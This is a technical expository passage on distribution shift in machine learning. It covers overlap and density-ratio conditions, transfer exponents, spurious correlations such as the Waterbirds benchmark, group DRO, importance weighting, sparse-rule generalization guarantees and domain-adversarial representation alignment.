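*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows how general the problem is in causal inference, where researchers compare treated and untreated people. Strict overlap requires everyone's probability of treatment, given their measured features, to lie between some η and 1 − η, where η is positive. By Bayes' theorem, this is the same as setting fixed upper and lower limits on the density ratio between the two groups. The paper proves that these limits also restrict how much the groups' feature averages can differ. Unless the features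 are highly correlated, the average difference per feature must shrink toward zero as the number of features grows. If the features are independent, it must shrink at a rate of one over the square root of the number of features.

Suppose a classifier's training features are independent and each equals 1 half the time. If the density ratio stays between 1/9 and 9, the result limits how far the features' test frequencies can differ from 50% on average. The limit is about 13 percentage points with 100 features, 4.2 with 1,000, and 1.3 with 10,000. A shift from 50% to 60% in each of 1,000 features is therefore too large for the density ratio to stay between 1/9 and 9.

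D'Amour and colleagues also connect overlap to how easily someone could tell the two groups apart. If the groups are equally large and the ratio stays between 1/9 and 9, no method can assign inputs to the right group more than 90% of the time. In the example with 1,000 features, a rule that checks whether an input has at least 550 ones is right more than 99.9% of the time. They mention exceptions besides strong correlation. For instance, if the groups differ only through a low-dimensional summary of the features, overlap on that summary is enough.

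Leaving out features would improve overlap, but it can undermine the other assumption, that the labelling rule stays fixed. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes this tension in treatment studies, where measuring more features makes it more plausible that the two groups are comparable once researchers account for those features, but less plausible that the groups overlap. Similarly, in the uncovered version of the cow and camel example, a learner that sees only the background has full overlap but faces concept shift. Adding the animal's shape restores a fixed labelling rule but removes the overlap.

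### Transfer with an unbounded density ratio

The density ratio compares probabilities one input at a time, so it doesn't account for what a label at one point implies about nearby points. If the probability of each label changes gradually across the input space, a learner can use neighbouring examples, and its accuracy depends on how many training examples lie close to a typical test input.

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, built a measure on this idea. Draw a ball of radius s around a test input, and compare the training probability inside the ball with the test probability inside it. The pair of distributions has transfer exponent γ if, for test inputs of total probability one and balls of every size,

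P(ball) ≥ c × s^γ × Q(ball)

for some constant c above zero, when the diameter of the input space is scaled to 1. The training distribution may thus become relatively sparse as the ball shrinks, but only at the rate of a power of s. The smallest γ that works measures the difficulty of transfer. A bounded density ratio gives γ = 0, and a test support that extends outside the training support gives an infinite γ.

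Many cases lie in between. If test inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 and the training density is proportional to |x|^γ, the density ratio is infinite at zero, but the transfer exponent is γ. In the earlier example of a square and its diagonal, no density ratio exists, but the exponent is 1, the dimension of the square minus that of the diagonal. Transfer is possible there because the label probabilities change gradually, which excludes rules that differ only on the diagonal.

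Kpotufe and Martinet determined the best possible rate of learning for each exponent, and showed that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a majority vote among the k closest examples, essentially achieves it. The rate determines how many labelled test examples a training sample is worth. Suppose test inputs vary along one dimension and label probabilities change at most in proportion to distance. Ignoring constants, n training examples are then worth n^(3/(3+γ)) test examples, so 10,000 training examples are worth 10,000 test examples when γ = 0, about 1,000 when γ = 1 (as on the diagonal) and about 100 when γ = 3. Even a learner that knows both input distributions exactly can't beat this rate in the worst case, so importance weights can't either.

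They also designed a method that starts with the labelled training examples and requests a test input's label only if too few of its nearest neighbours are already labelled. When the training sample is large enough for the exponent, the method very probably requests no test labels, even though it is not given the exponent's value.

The transfer exponent depends on the worst region of the test distribution, however small. *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression* (Pathak, Ma and Wainwright, 2022) replaces the worst case with an average. Its measure is the average, over test inputs, of one divided by the training probability of a ball around the input. A ball's training probability times n is the expected number of training examples inside it, so the measure divided by n roughly indicates how noisy a local average will be at a typical test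 input. A larger ball contains more examples, which reduces the noise, but it also includes more distant ones, whose outcomes may differ. The best radius balances these two sources of error. If the density ratio is at most B, this analysis again gives an effective sample size of n/B.

The two measures can give different guarantees for the same problem. Suppose test inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the training density is 2x, which falls to zero at x = 0. The transfer exponent is then 1, which guarantees a squared error of order n^(−1/2) if the outcome changes at most in proportion to the distance between inputs. Pathak and colleagues obtain n^(−2/3), up to constants and logarithms, because few test inputs lie near zero, where training data are scarce. Ignoring those factors, their guarantee is about ten times smaller with a million examples. However, the two guarantees coincide for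 the hardest pair of distributions with a given transfer exponent. Their results concern numerical outcomes, but they also apply to two-label classification if the learner estimates the probability of one label and predicts that label whenever the estimate is at least one half. The excess error rate is then at most twice the average error of the estimate.

Both measures can become infinite when inputs have no upper limit, as may be the case for waiting times or incomes. In *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, Zamolodtchikov (2026) therefore raises one over the training density to a power and averages the result over the test distribution. The critical power, below which this average is finite, determines the rate of learning. For example, waiting times might be exponentially distributed with a mean of one minute in training and two minutes at test time. The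 density ratio is then unbounded and M is infinite, so the standard guarantees for importance weighting don't apply. But the critical power is 1/2, and for a bounded outcome that changes at most in proportion to distance, the squared error still falls almost as fast as n^(−1/2), compared with about n^(−2/3) without the shift. The theory excludes normal distributions and densities that fall gradually to zero at a point, such as 2x.

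All these measures assume that test inputs have training inputs nearby, but a strong assumption about the form of the rule can make this unnecessary. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that if the true and learned functions are both low-degree polynomials over continuous inputs, a small training error implies a fairly small test error under mild conditions, in some cases even when the supports are disjoint. Two such polynomials can't stay very close over a whole region and then diverge abruptly outside it.

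This argument fails for features with only two values. Kalavasis and colleagues show this with a function that is zero on all the training data because one feature never changes there. The uncovered version of the cow and camel example fails in a similar way. If shape is coded as +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and background as +1 for grass and −1 for sand, the shape rule and the background rule are both polynomials of degree one, so limiting the degree does not exclude the background rule.

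## Feature combinations that are present in training but rare

In the covered version of the cow and camel example, ERM over the sixteen classifiers finds the shape rule once the sample contains both kinds of mismatched picture. Neural networks often do worse, because they can fit every training picture, including the mismatched ones, and still label new cows on sand as camels. So even though containment ensures that enough data will single out the right rule, a given training method may not find it.

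Real cows vary in shape, and a large network can fit the training photographs in many ways, for instance by using the background to classify most of them and memorizing the exceptions. The training algorithm determines which fit the network learns. Relying on the background can even improve predictions on the training distribution, as *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for a class of regression models.

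*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) identifies two mechanisms, one geometric and one statistical, by which training goes wrong even when the relevant features determine the label perfectly and a simple boundary separates the classes.

### A small minority makes the background worth using

Both mechanisms appear in linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add the results into a score, and output "cow" if the score is positive and "camel" if it is negative. The max-margin classifier has the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. Equivalently, it has the weights with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) among all those that give every training cow a score of at least 1 and every training camel a score of at most −1.

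Suppose the shape feature measures how clearly an animal looks like a cow (positive) or a camel (negative), and the background feature is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Among thousands of pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, a few show indistinct animals with shape values of only 0.1 or −0.1. The few pictures with the backgrounds swapped show only clear animals, with values of 1 or −1. A classifier that ignores the background needs a shape weight of 10 to give the indistinct cows a score of 1. But a shape weight of 1.82 and a background weight of 0.82 also work. An indistinct cow on grass then scores 0.18 + 0.82 = 1, and a clear cow on sand scores 1.82 − 0.82 = 1. These weights have a norm of about 2 instead of 10, and they define the max-margin classifier. It makes no training errors, but it mislabels every cow on sand with a shape value below 0.45.

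A large enough sample would include indistinct animals on the wrong background. The max-margin weights would then be 10 for shape and 0 for background.

Nagarajan and colleagues proved a general version. Let r be the norm needed to fit the mismatched examples using only the relevant features, divided by the norm needed to fit all the examples that way. Ignoring small terms, the background weight lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. As mismatched examples become rarer, r falls toward zero and the background weight rises to at least about 1. Reversing the background then changes a score by at least about 2, enough to turn a correct score of 1 into −1. The argument depends on larger samples needing larger norms. They confirmed this pattern on handwritten digits and small photographs but did not explain it.

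They also tested the mechanism on health records, where the task was to sort people into two levels of obesity. A max-margin classifier trained on the original data classified every test record correctly. They then selected training data in which use of public transport matched the label for 581 people and contradicted it for 10. A classifier trained on this data correctly classified 99.5% of test records where transport matched the label and 57.2% of those where it didn't.

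A rare feature can reduce accuracy even when it has no obvious link to the label. In another experiment, a network learned to tell cats from dogs on 18,000 photographs. Nearly all were tinted blue and about 20 were tinted green, with the tint independent of the animal. The network's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points when all the test photographs were green. The drop was smaller when one in ten training photographs was green.

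### Gradient descent is slow to drop the background

When all animals are equally clear, so that shape and background are each either +1 or −1, the max-margin classifier uses only shape, however rare the mismatched pictures are. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, approaches this classifier very slowly.

Write a for the shape weight, b for the background weight and p for the share of matched pictures. Measured in favour of the correct label, matched pictures score a + b and mismatched ones a − b. If the loss on each picture is e to the power of minus its score, the average loss is

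p e^−(a+b) + (1 − p) e^−(a−b).

For training that starts from zero weights and takes very small steps, Nagarajan and colleagues solved for the weights after training time t:

a + b = ln(1 + 2pt) and a − b = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

In the covered version, p is 0.9.

| Training time t | Shape weight a | Background weight b | b divided by a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
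| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

At first all pictures have the same loss, so the matched majority dominates and b grows 0.8 times as fast as a. Later the mismatched pictures have the higher loss, so b levels off at about 1.10, but it never shrinks. Its influence declines only because a keeps growing logarithmically, and reducing b/a to 1% would take a training time of about 10^48. With equal numbers of matched and mismatched pictures, b stays at zero.

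This classifier labels all four kinds of picture correctly at every stage, because a is always larger than b. But its margin is smaller for mismatched pictures. At t = 10, a cow on sand scores 1.10 and a cow on grass scores 2.94. If something hides part of the animal and lowers its shape value to 0.4, the classifier still labels the cow on grass correctly but labels the cow on sand a camel. In the uncovered version, p is 1 and a − b stays at zero, so a mismatched picture's score favours neither label.

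To look for this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues paired each training image with every value of an added marker, then duplicated the images whose marker matched the label until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication doesn't change where the points lie, so the geometric mechanism can't explain any difference between networks trained on the balanced and imbalanced data. Networks trained on the imbalanced data relied more on the marker. But on photographs, even the network trained on balanced data was not fully robust, and they took this as a hint that there are further causes specific to neural networks.

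### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The standard test of such failures is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* lists the number of training images for each of the four combinations of bird and background.

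| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. Average accuracy weights the groups by their share of the training data, so it can hide a high error rate on a small group. Waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training pictures, so an error rate of 40% on them would lower the average by about half a percentage point. The density-ratio bound doesn't help either, because a test set made up entirely of these pictures has a ratio of about 86.

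Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network, that had already been trained on general photographs. With ordinary ERM it fitted every training picture and reached 97.3% average accuracy, but only 60.0% on the worst group. They compared this with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the highest average loss of any group instead of the overall average and requires a group label for every training picture. They also varied the L2 penalty, which discourages large weights by adding a multiple of their squared norm to the loss.

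| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, usual penalty | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, usual penalty | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| ERM, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| ERM, best settings | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Rare groups weighted up, best settings | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO, best settings | 93.5% | 91.4% |

A strong penalty prevents the network from fitting every training example. Accuracy on the rare groups then falls under ERM but stays high under group DRO, so the penalty helps only with a suitable objective. Stopping after a single pass through the data had a similar effect, with worst-group accuracy of 6.7% for ERM and 86.0% for group DRO. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender, group DRO with the usual penalty reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%,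 no better than ERM. The strong penalty raised it to 86.7%.

### Why importance weighting fades

Weighting up the rare groups is a form of importance weighting, and it did well on Waterbirds with suitable settings. But it often has no effect in a network that trains long enough to fit all its data. With the exponential loss, multiplying a picture's loss by nine is the same as lowering its score by ln 9, or about 2.2. Once the network labels every training picture correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by making all its scores larger, so a difference of 2.2 eventually becomes negligible.

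Importance weighting can therefore remove the statistical mechanism but not the geometric one. In the two-feature example, giving both groups equal total weight has the same effect as setting p to one half, and b stays at zero. In the example with indistinct animals, the max-margin classifier depends only on where the training points lie, so positive importance weights cannot change it.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, showed that the effect of importance weighting fades as training continues. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly influenced how many test images the networks classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data most weightings made no visible difference. They saw the same pattern in a language model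 trained to identify pairs of sentences with the same meaning, although it took over 100 passes to settle, compared with the usual three or four. Weighting may therefore appear to work only because training stopped early. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

An L2 penalty restored part of the effect of importance weighting because it keeps the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training but doesn't penalize large network weights, did not. Byrd and Lipton found relying on an L2 penalty unsatisfactory because the influence of the importance weights then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty, which nobody knows how to choose correctly.

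### Discarding data and retraining the last layer

Discarding examples from the larger groups does change where the training points lie. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, compared this method with weighting across models of different sizes. With weighting, larger models did worse on rare groups. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error rate of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit all the training data exceeded 60%. They attribute this to training favouring solutions that memorize few examples. If the spurious feature is clearer than the relevant ones, a model that uses it has to memorize only the small minority, whereas a model that uses the relevant features has to memorize every example in the dataset where those features are unclear.

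When they instead cut every group to the size of the smallest, larger models did better. A large network trained on 3.4% of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, slightly below the 11.3% of the best weighted network. On Waterbirds this approach keeps only 224 images. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a related result for max-margin classifiers when extreme examples are fairly common, so that a large majority group contains more hard cases than a small minority. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that simple balancing matched the best specialised methods of the time.

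A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) checked this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by training networks on versions of Waterbirds and testing them on the same kinds of birds against a plain grey background.

| Share of training birds on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
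|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The networks could identify the birds almost equally well in all three cases, so the problem was mostly how their last layer combined information about bird and background. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the rest of the network fixed and retrained only the last layer on a small, held-out set with groups of equal size. This matched or outperformed the best methods of the time on standard tests. Earlier training on general photographs may have supplied some of the bird features, but they found similar results without that training on composite images of digits and clothing. But they could not accurately recover the relevant feature when it was a photograph of a car or truck, paired with a much easier digit that always matched the label in training.

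Last-layer retraining also needs mismatched examples. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that it fails without data from the minority groups. Nearly all these methods get extra help because researchers tune them on validation sets in which rare groups are well represented. Idrissi and colleagues concluded that group labels matter more at this stage, for choosing between models, than during training.

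### Results in 2025 and 2026

Plain ERM has hardly improved on Waterbirds. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 64.9% for ERM, or 46.4% when training contains no mismatched pictures. The group DRO figure of 91.4% from 2019 is still competitive. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports 91.7% for a method that uses group labels only for validation.

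The larger advance is on feature combinations that are missing from the training set. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* trains vision-language models to ignore backgrounds before they learn the bird task. Worst-group accuracy then stays above 90% even if every bird in the Waterbirds training set is on its usual background, because the earlier training supplies the missing information.

Worst-group accuracy depends on which examples each group contains as well as on group sizes. *Mind the Tail* (2026) studies training on selected subsets of Waterbirds. Random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, which rose to 63.7% when it used the same group proportions as the paper's own selection method, but that method still did better. With the same proportions, choosing easy examples gave 64.0% and choosing difficult ones gave 52.2%. The contents of a rare group can also change after training.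 In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), most existing methods lost considerable worst-group accuracy when the mix of species within the minority groups of Waterbirds shifted, even though the groups themselves were the same.

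## Overlap on the relevant features alone

In the earlier example, the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph of a cat or dog. A new photograph with a yellow pixel there lies outside the training support, so guarantees that compare whole inputs don't cover it. Yet a classifier that ignores this pixel will do as well as before.

More generally, suppose the labelling rule and the classifier both depend only on a set A of features. The values of those features then determine whether the classifier is wrong, so its error rate depends only on their joint distribution. If that distribution is the same in training and at test time, so is the error rate, no matter how much the other features change. Aaronson and colleagues develop this observation into a theory of when classifiers generalise.

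### Grue and the preference for few features

A rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of an input's n features. Goodman's "grue" puzzle can be modeled with two features, the time t and a number e that is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. A rule outputs 1 for green and 0 for blue, so "emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" is the rule f(t, e) = e, which is 1-sparse. The grue rule equals e before some time T and 1 − e from then on, so it depends on both features. If all the examples come from before T, both rules fit them perfectly, but a learner that considers only 1-sparse rules can't choose grue.

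The general theorem assumes that the true rule is k-sparse and belongs to the hypothesis class. Let d be the VC dimension of the rules available on any k given features. Take a sample of at least

C × (d + k log n) / ε × log(1 / (δε))

training examples, where C is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule in the class that fits the whole sample has a test error rate of at most ε. This holds for every test distribution that matches the training distribution on the features that either the fitted rule or the true rule uses. There are at most 2k such features, and the learner doesn't need to know which ones the true rule uses.

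The term k log n comes from having to search for the relevant features. There are at most n^k ways to choose them, and each choice gives one copy of the basic set of rules. If the copies together can label D inputs in all 2^D ways, one copy must produce at least 2^D/n^k of those labellings. Each copy has VC dimension d, which limits how many labellings it can produce, so D is at most 4d + 10k ln n. Applying the classical theorem for a single distribution to the combined class gives the error rate on the training distribution. This rate carries over to the test distribution because the two distributions match on the relevant features.

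With k = 2, increasing the number of features from a thousand to a million only doubles k log n, from 13.8 to 27.6 in natural logarithms. If the features are binary and the class contains every rule on two of them, d is 4, and the limit on D rises from about 154 to about 292. A thousandfold increase in features therefore requires less than twice as many examples.

### Why the learned rule's features count too

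Aaronson and colleagues show that it isn't enough for the two distributions to match on only the features that the true rule uses. Let x₁ be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let x₂ be 0 if the corner pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The true rule is x₁. The exclusive or (XOR) of the two features is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

| Photograph | x₁ | x₂ | True rule | XOR rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
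| Cat, red pixel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog, red pixel | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat, yellow pixel | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog, yellow pixel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If all training photographs have a red pixel, the XOR rule fits them perfectly. If all test photographs have a yellow pixel, the rule is always wrong, even if the proportions of cats and dogs are the same as in training. A learner limited to 1-sparse rules can't choose XOR, but one that allows two features can, and the theorem then gives a guarantee only for test distributions in which the pixel stays red.

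Different rules that fit the same data can therefore have guarantees for different test distributions. In the uncovered version of the cow and camel example, the shape rule's guarantee holds because the rule uses only shape, and half the pictures show cows both in training and at test time. The background rule's guarantee would require the distributions to match on shape and background together, and they don't. But both rules are 1-sparse and fit the training data, so a developer who doesn't already know that shape matters can't tell which one has the guarantee.

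### Partial overlap and imperfect rules

The guarantee still holds when the two distributions differ on the relevant features, as long as the weight ratio, calculated on those features alone, is at least r. The sample size formula then uses rε in place of ε, so the required sample grows roughly in proportion to 1/r. In the covered version r is 1/9, and it stays at 1/9 if we add a million irrelevant features that all take new values at test time.

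Another theorem drops the assumption that some rule is always right. Let opt be the lowest training error rate of any k-sparse rule in the class, and let λ be the lowest sum of training and test error rates that a single such rule achieves. Call that rule f*. If the weight ratio is at least r on the features that f* or the learned rule uses, a large enough sample ensures that the rule with the lowest error on it has

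test error rate ≤ (opt + λ) / r + ε.

The proof compares the learned rule with f*. In training, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their training error rates. Dividing that sum by r gives an upper limit on their disagreement rate at test time, and adding the test error rate of f* gives the bound.

Even small values of opt and λ can produce a large bound. If opt is 2% and λ is 5%, the bound is 7% plus ε when the distributions match on the relevant features, but 63% plus ε when r is 1/9. The required sample also grows in proportion to 1/r², so at r = 1/9 it is 81 times as large instead of nine.

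### Directions instead of features

A photograph's brightness is the average of all its pixels, so a rule that depends only on brightness isn't sparse, but it depends on just one weighted sum of the features. Aaronson and colleagues extend their theorems to such rules, which they call subspace juntas. A subspace junta reduces the n features to k weighted sums and applies a function g to them. A sparse rule is the special case in which each sum contains a single feature. The guarantees still hold if the training and test distributions overlap on the directions that the true and learned rules use. Rotating the coordinates doesn't affect this result.

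This generality requires more data. With n features, rules that compare one weighted sum with zero already have VC dimension n, so going from a thousand features to a million multiplies the VC dimension by a thousand.

The function g also needs some restriction. Suppose g outputs 1 when the whole part of its input is odd and 0 when it is even. Even though this function is fixed, a free choice of weights lets it produce any labelling of any number of points. For example, if three points lie at 2, 4 and 8 along one axis and that axis has a weight of 0.625, the products are 1.25, 2.5 and 5. Their whole parts are 1, 2 and 5, so the labels are 1, 0 and 1. Other weights give the other seven labellings. The problem disappears if g combines a fixed number of polynomial inequalities of limited degree, a condition that many common neural networks satisfy.

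### Who chooses the features?

Goodman's objection applies to this theory too. If we replace the feature e with one that equals e before time T and 1 − e afterwards, the grue rule depends on one feature and the green rule on two. The subspace version doesn't help, because although rotations don't affect it, this kind of redefinition does. Aaronson and colleagues assume that we observe the world through distinguished features, such as sight and sound. For photographs, the given features are pixels, and no small set of pixels records whether an animal is a cow.

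The theorems also apply only to learners that choose a sparse rule, and finding efficient algorithms for this remains an open problem. Ordinary training isn't designed to find sparse rules. The first layer of a network usually mixes many pixels, so the network's output may depend at least slightly on all of them, and the theorems don't cover even slight dependence. The dependence is sometimes large, as in the network from Nagarajan and colleagues that did much worse on green-tinted photographs.

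Aaronson and colleagues ran one experiment on real data. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict from 2024 census data whether Californians earned more than $50,000 a year, and tested it on Texans. The data had 711 columns, including 287 from the features usually used for this task. An L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the weights' absolute values to the loss, set many weights to zero. Weakening the penalty let the classifier use more columns. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on high and low earners.

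| Columns used (average) | New Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas peaked at about 100 columns, while accuracy in California hardly changed beyond that point. The classifier with 702 columns did as well as any in California but was almost ten points worse than the best in Texas. Using fewer columns did not always help, since the classifier with eight did worse in Texas than the one with 604. Accuracy in Texas fell most steeply between 672 and 702 columns, when the classifier gained very few new features. A weaker penalty also allows larger weights, which may explain part of the fall. Aaronson and colleagues compared the two states one column at a time, not on the joint distribution that their theorems require, and they describe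 the result as an association. The result is also weak evidence about neural networks.

### Representations in which training and test inputs look alike

When nobody can list the relevant features, a network may be able to learn them. Many methods train an encoder, which turns each input into a representation, together with a classifier that takes only the representation as input. They aim for low training error and for representations that have the same distribution in training and at test time, and they use unlabelled test inputs to compare the two distributions. In domain-adversarial training, a second network learns to distinguish training representations from test representations, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. In the cat and dog example, an encoder that drops the corner pixel would achieve both aims.

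The usual justification is the bound for similar inputs and a good joint classifier, which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved for every classifier h in a class:

test error of h ≤ training error of h + D + λ.

D is the most that any two classifiers in the class can differ in how often they disagree between training and test time. As before, λ is the lowest sum of training and test error for a single classifier, and h* is that classifier. At test time, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree at most D more often than in training, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and D gives the bound.

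A developer can estimate D without labels for the task by training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, mixed in equal numbers. If the best classifier of the right kind misclassifies a share s of the inputs, D is 1 − 2s. In the covered version, guessing "test" for every mismatched picture is wrong 10% of the time, so D is 0.8. When the corner pixel is always red in training and yellow at test time, the true rule and the XOR rule always agree in training and never at test time, so D is 1 and the bound is useless. This is why Aaronson and colleagues consider the bound too conservative. Dropping the pixel reduces D to 0.

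Estimating λ usually requires labelled test data, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out, and the choice of representation can increase it. The square that Johansson and colleagues divide into quarters shows how badly this can go. Training points fill the upper left and lower right, test points fill the other two quarters, and the label is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower. (The printed version has a wrong index and a threshold that points the wrong way.)

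Taken separately, height and horizontal position each have the same distribution in training and at test time, and either one is enough to classify every training point correctly. The rule "1 if the point is in the upper half" also classifies every test point correctly, while the rule "1 if the point is on the left" gets every test point wrong.

| What the classifier sees | Training error | D | λ | Test error |
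|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Horizontal position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1, depending on the rule chosen |

When the classifier uses both coordinates, the problem shows up in D. Once the encoder has discarded height, D falls to zero and λ rises to one, but detecting the rise in λ requires labelled test data. Johansson and colleagues prove that restricting the classifier to a representation can never increase D or reduce λ. A method that minimises training error and D may therefore leave the bound no lower than before.

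There is some evidence that this happens in practice. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an earlier finding that the best joint error was much higher on features from domain-adversarial training than on features from a standard network trained on general photographs.

### Why matching densities asks too much

Making the training and test distributions of representations identical can do harm even when the training support contains the test support. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) points out that a classifier must then predict each class as often in test as in training. Suppose half the training pictures but only 10% of the test pictures show cows. A classifier that is always right in training will answer "cow" for half the test pictures, so at least 40% of its test answers will be wrong. The relation between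 representation and label must therefore differ between training and test, which means that matching the representations can itself create concept shift. *Adversarial Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Conditional and Label Shift* (2021) draws the same conclusion.

Johansson and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained on all ten digits and removed some from the unlabelled test set. Containment holds however many they remove, so plain ERM should do well, but the domain-adversarial network did steadily worse as they removed more. In a second test, the test digits had photographic backgrounds, which never occurred in training. Alignment helped when few digits were missing, but with enough missing, it did no better than training without alignment.

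They then kept each encoder fixed and retrained the classifier on top of it with labelled test data. The retrained classifier was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on labelled test data, so the representation still contained most of the information about the digits. The joint error can still be high. In the example of the square, horizontal position predicts every test label, but only if the classifier reverses the rule it learned in training.

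### Measuring only the missing support

Johansson and colleagues propose the support sufficiency divergence, which ignores differences in density wherever training data are plentiful enough. An input lacks sufficient support if its training density is below a chosen threshold τ and no higher than its test density. The divergence is the total test probability of such inputs minus their total training probability. For the cow and camel pictures, we can use probabilities instead of densities. In the covered version, each mismatched kind of picture has a training probability of 5%, so the divergence is zero for any threshold up to 5%. In the uncovered version, it is 90% for any threshold up to 50%.

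Johansson and colleagues compare their divergence with maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between distributions, on two pairs of distributions. In the first pair, the training support covers all of the test support, and in the second, it leaves a significant part uncovered. The maximum mean discrepancy is smaller for the second pair, while their divergence is 0 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second.

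They also prove a bound for classifiers that use a representation:

test error ≤ weighted training error + support sufficiency divergence + information loss.

A training example's weight is its density ratio if its density is at least τ, and 1 otherwise. In the covered version with τ at 5%, all three terms are zero for the shape rule, whereas the bound with D only limits its error rate to 80%. Raising τ limits the largest weights, which makes the weighted error easier to estimate, but it can increase the divergence. With τ at 10%, the divergence in the covered version is 80%.

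The information loss results from using a representation that is not invertible, meaning that different inputs can have the same representation. The label probabilities for a representation then depend on how common each of those inputs is, which can change between environments. The information loss equals the classifier's average test loss minus what that average would be if each representation had the same label probabilities as in training.

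In the uncovered version, all grassy pictures show cows in training, but only 10% do at test time. If the encoder keeps only the background, the background rule has a test error of 90%. Its error would be zero if the labels followed the training pattern, so the information loss is 90%. The divergence is zero because both backgrounds are equally common in training and at test time. If the encoder keeps the whole picture, the divergence is 90% and the information loss is zero. Unlabelled pictures can reveal the divergence but not the information loss, so discarding the shape makes the problem impossible to detect without labels.

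An invertible representation loses no information, but it doesn't improve the overlap. Johansson and colleagues conjecture that, if labels change smoothly enough, representations closer to invertible lose less information. This could justify training the encoder to keep enough information to reconstruct the input, though that would not identify which details the encoder can safely discard.

### Aligning supports

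If containment is what matters, an encoder could be trained to align only the supports of the representations, without matching their densities. *Adversarial Support Alignment* (Tong, Garipov and colleagues, 2022) does this with a measure that adds the average distance from a training representation to the test support and the average distance from a test representation to the training support. The sum is zero exactly when the supports are equal. The second average alone would measure containment of the test support in the training support.

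Distances between supports are hard to compute when representations have many dimensions. Tong and colleagues therefore train a discriminator to output the probability that a representation comes from the training data. If p and q are the training and test densities, the best possible output is p/(p + q). This is 1 where only training representations occur, 0 where only test representations occur, and in between where both do. Tong and colleagues prove that, if the densities have fixed upper and lower limits on their supports, the original supports are equal exactly when the supports of these outputs are equal. The method can therefore compare single numbers, matching each with its nearest neighbour from the other distribution. Making every pair of small batches match is almost the same as matching densities, so the method also compares each batch with up to 1,000 stored outputs from earlier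 batches.

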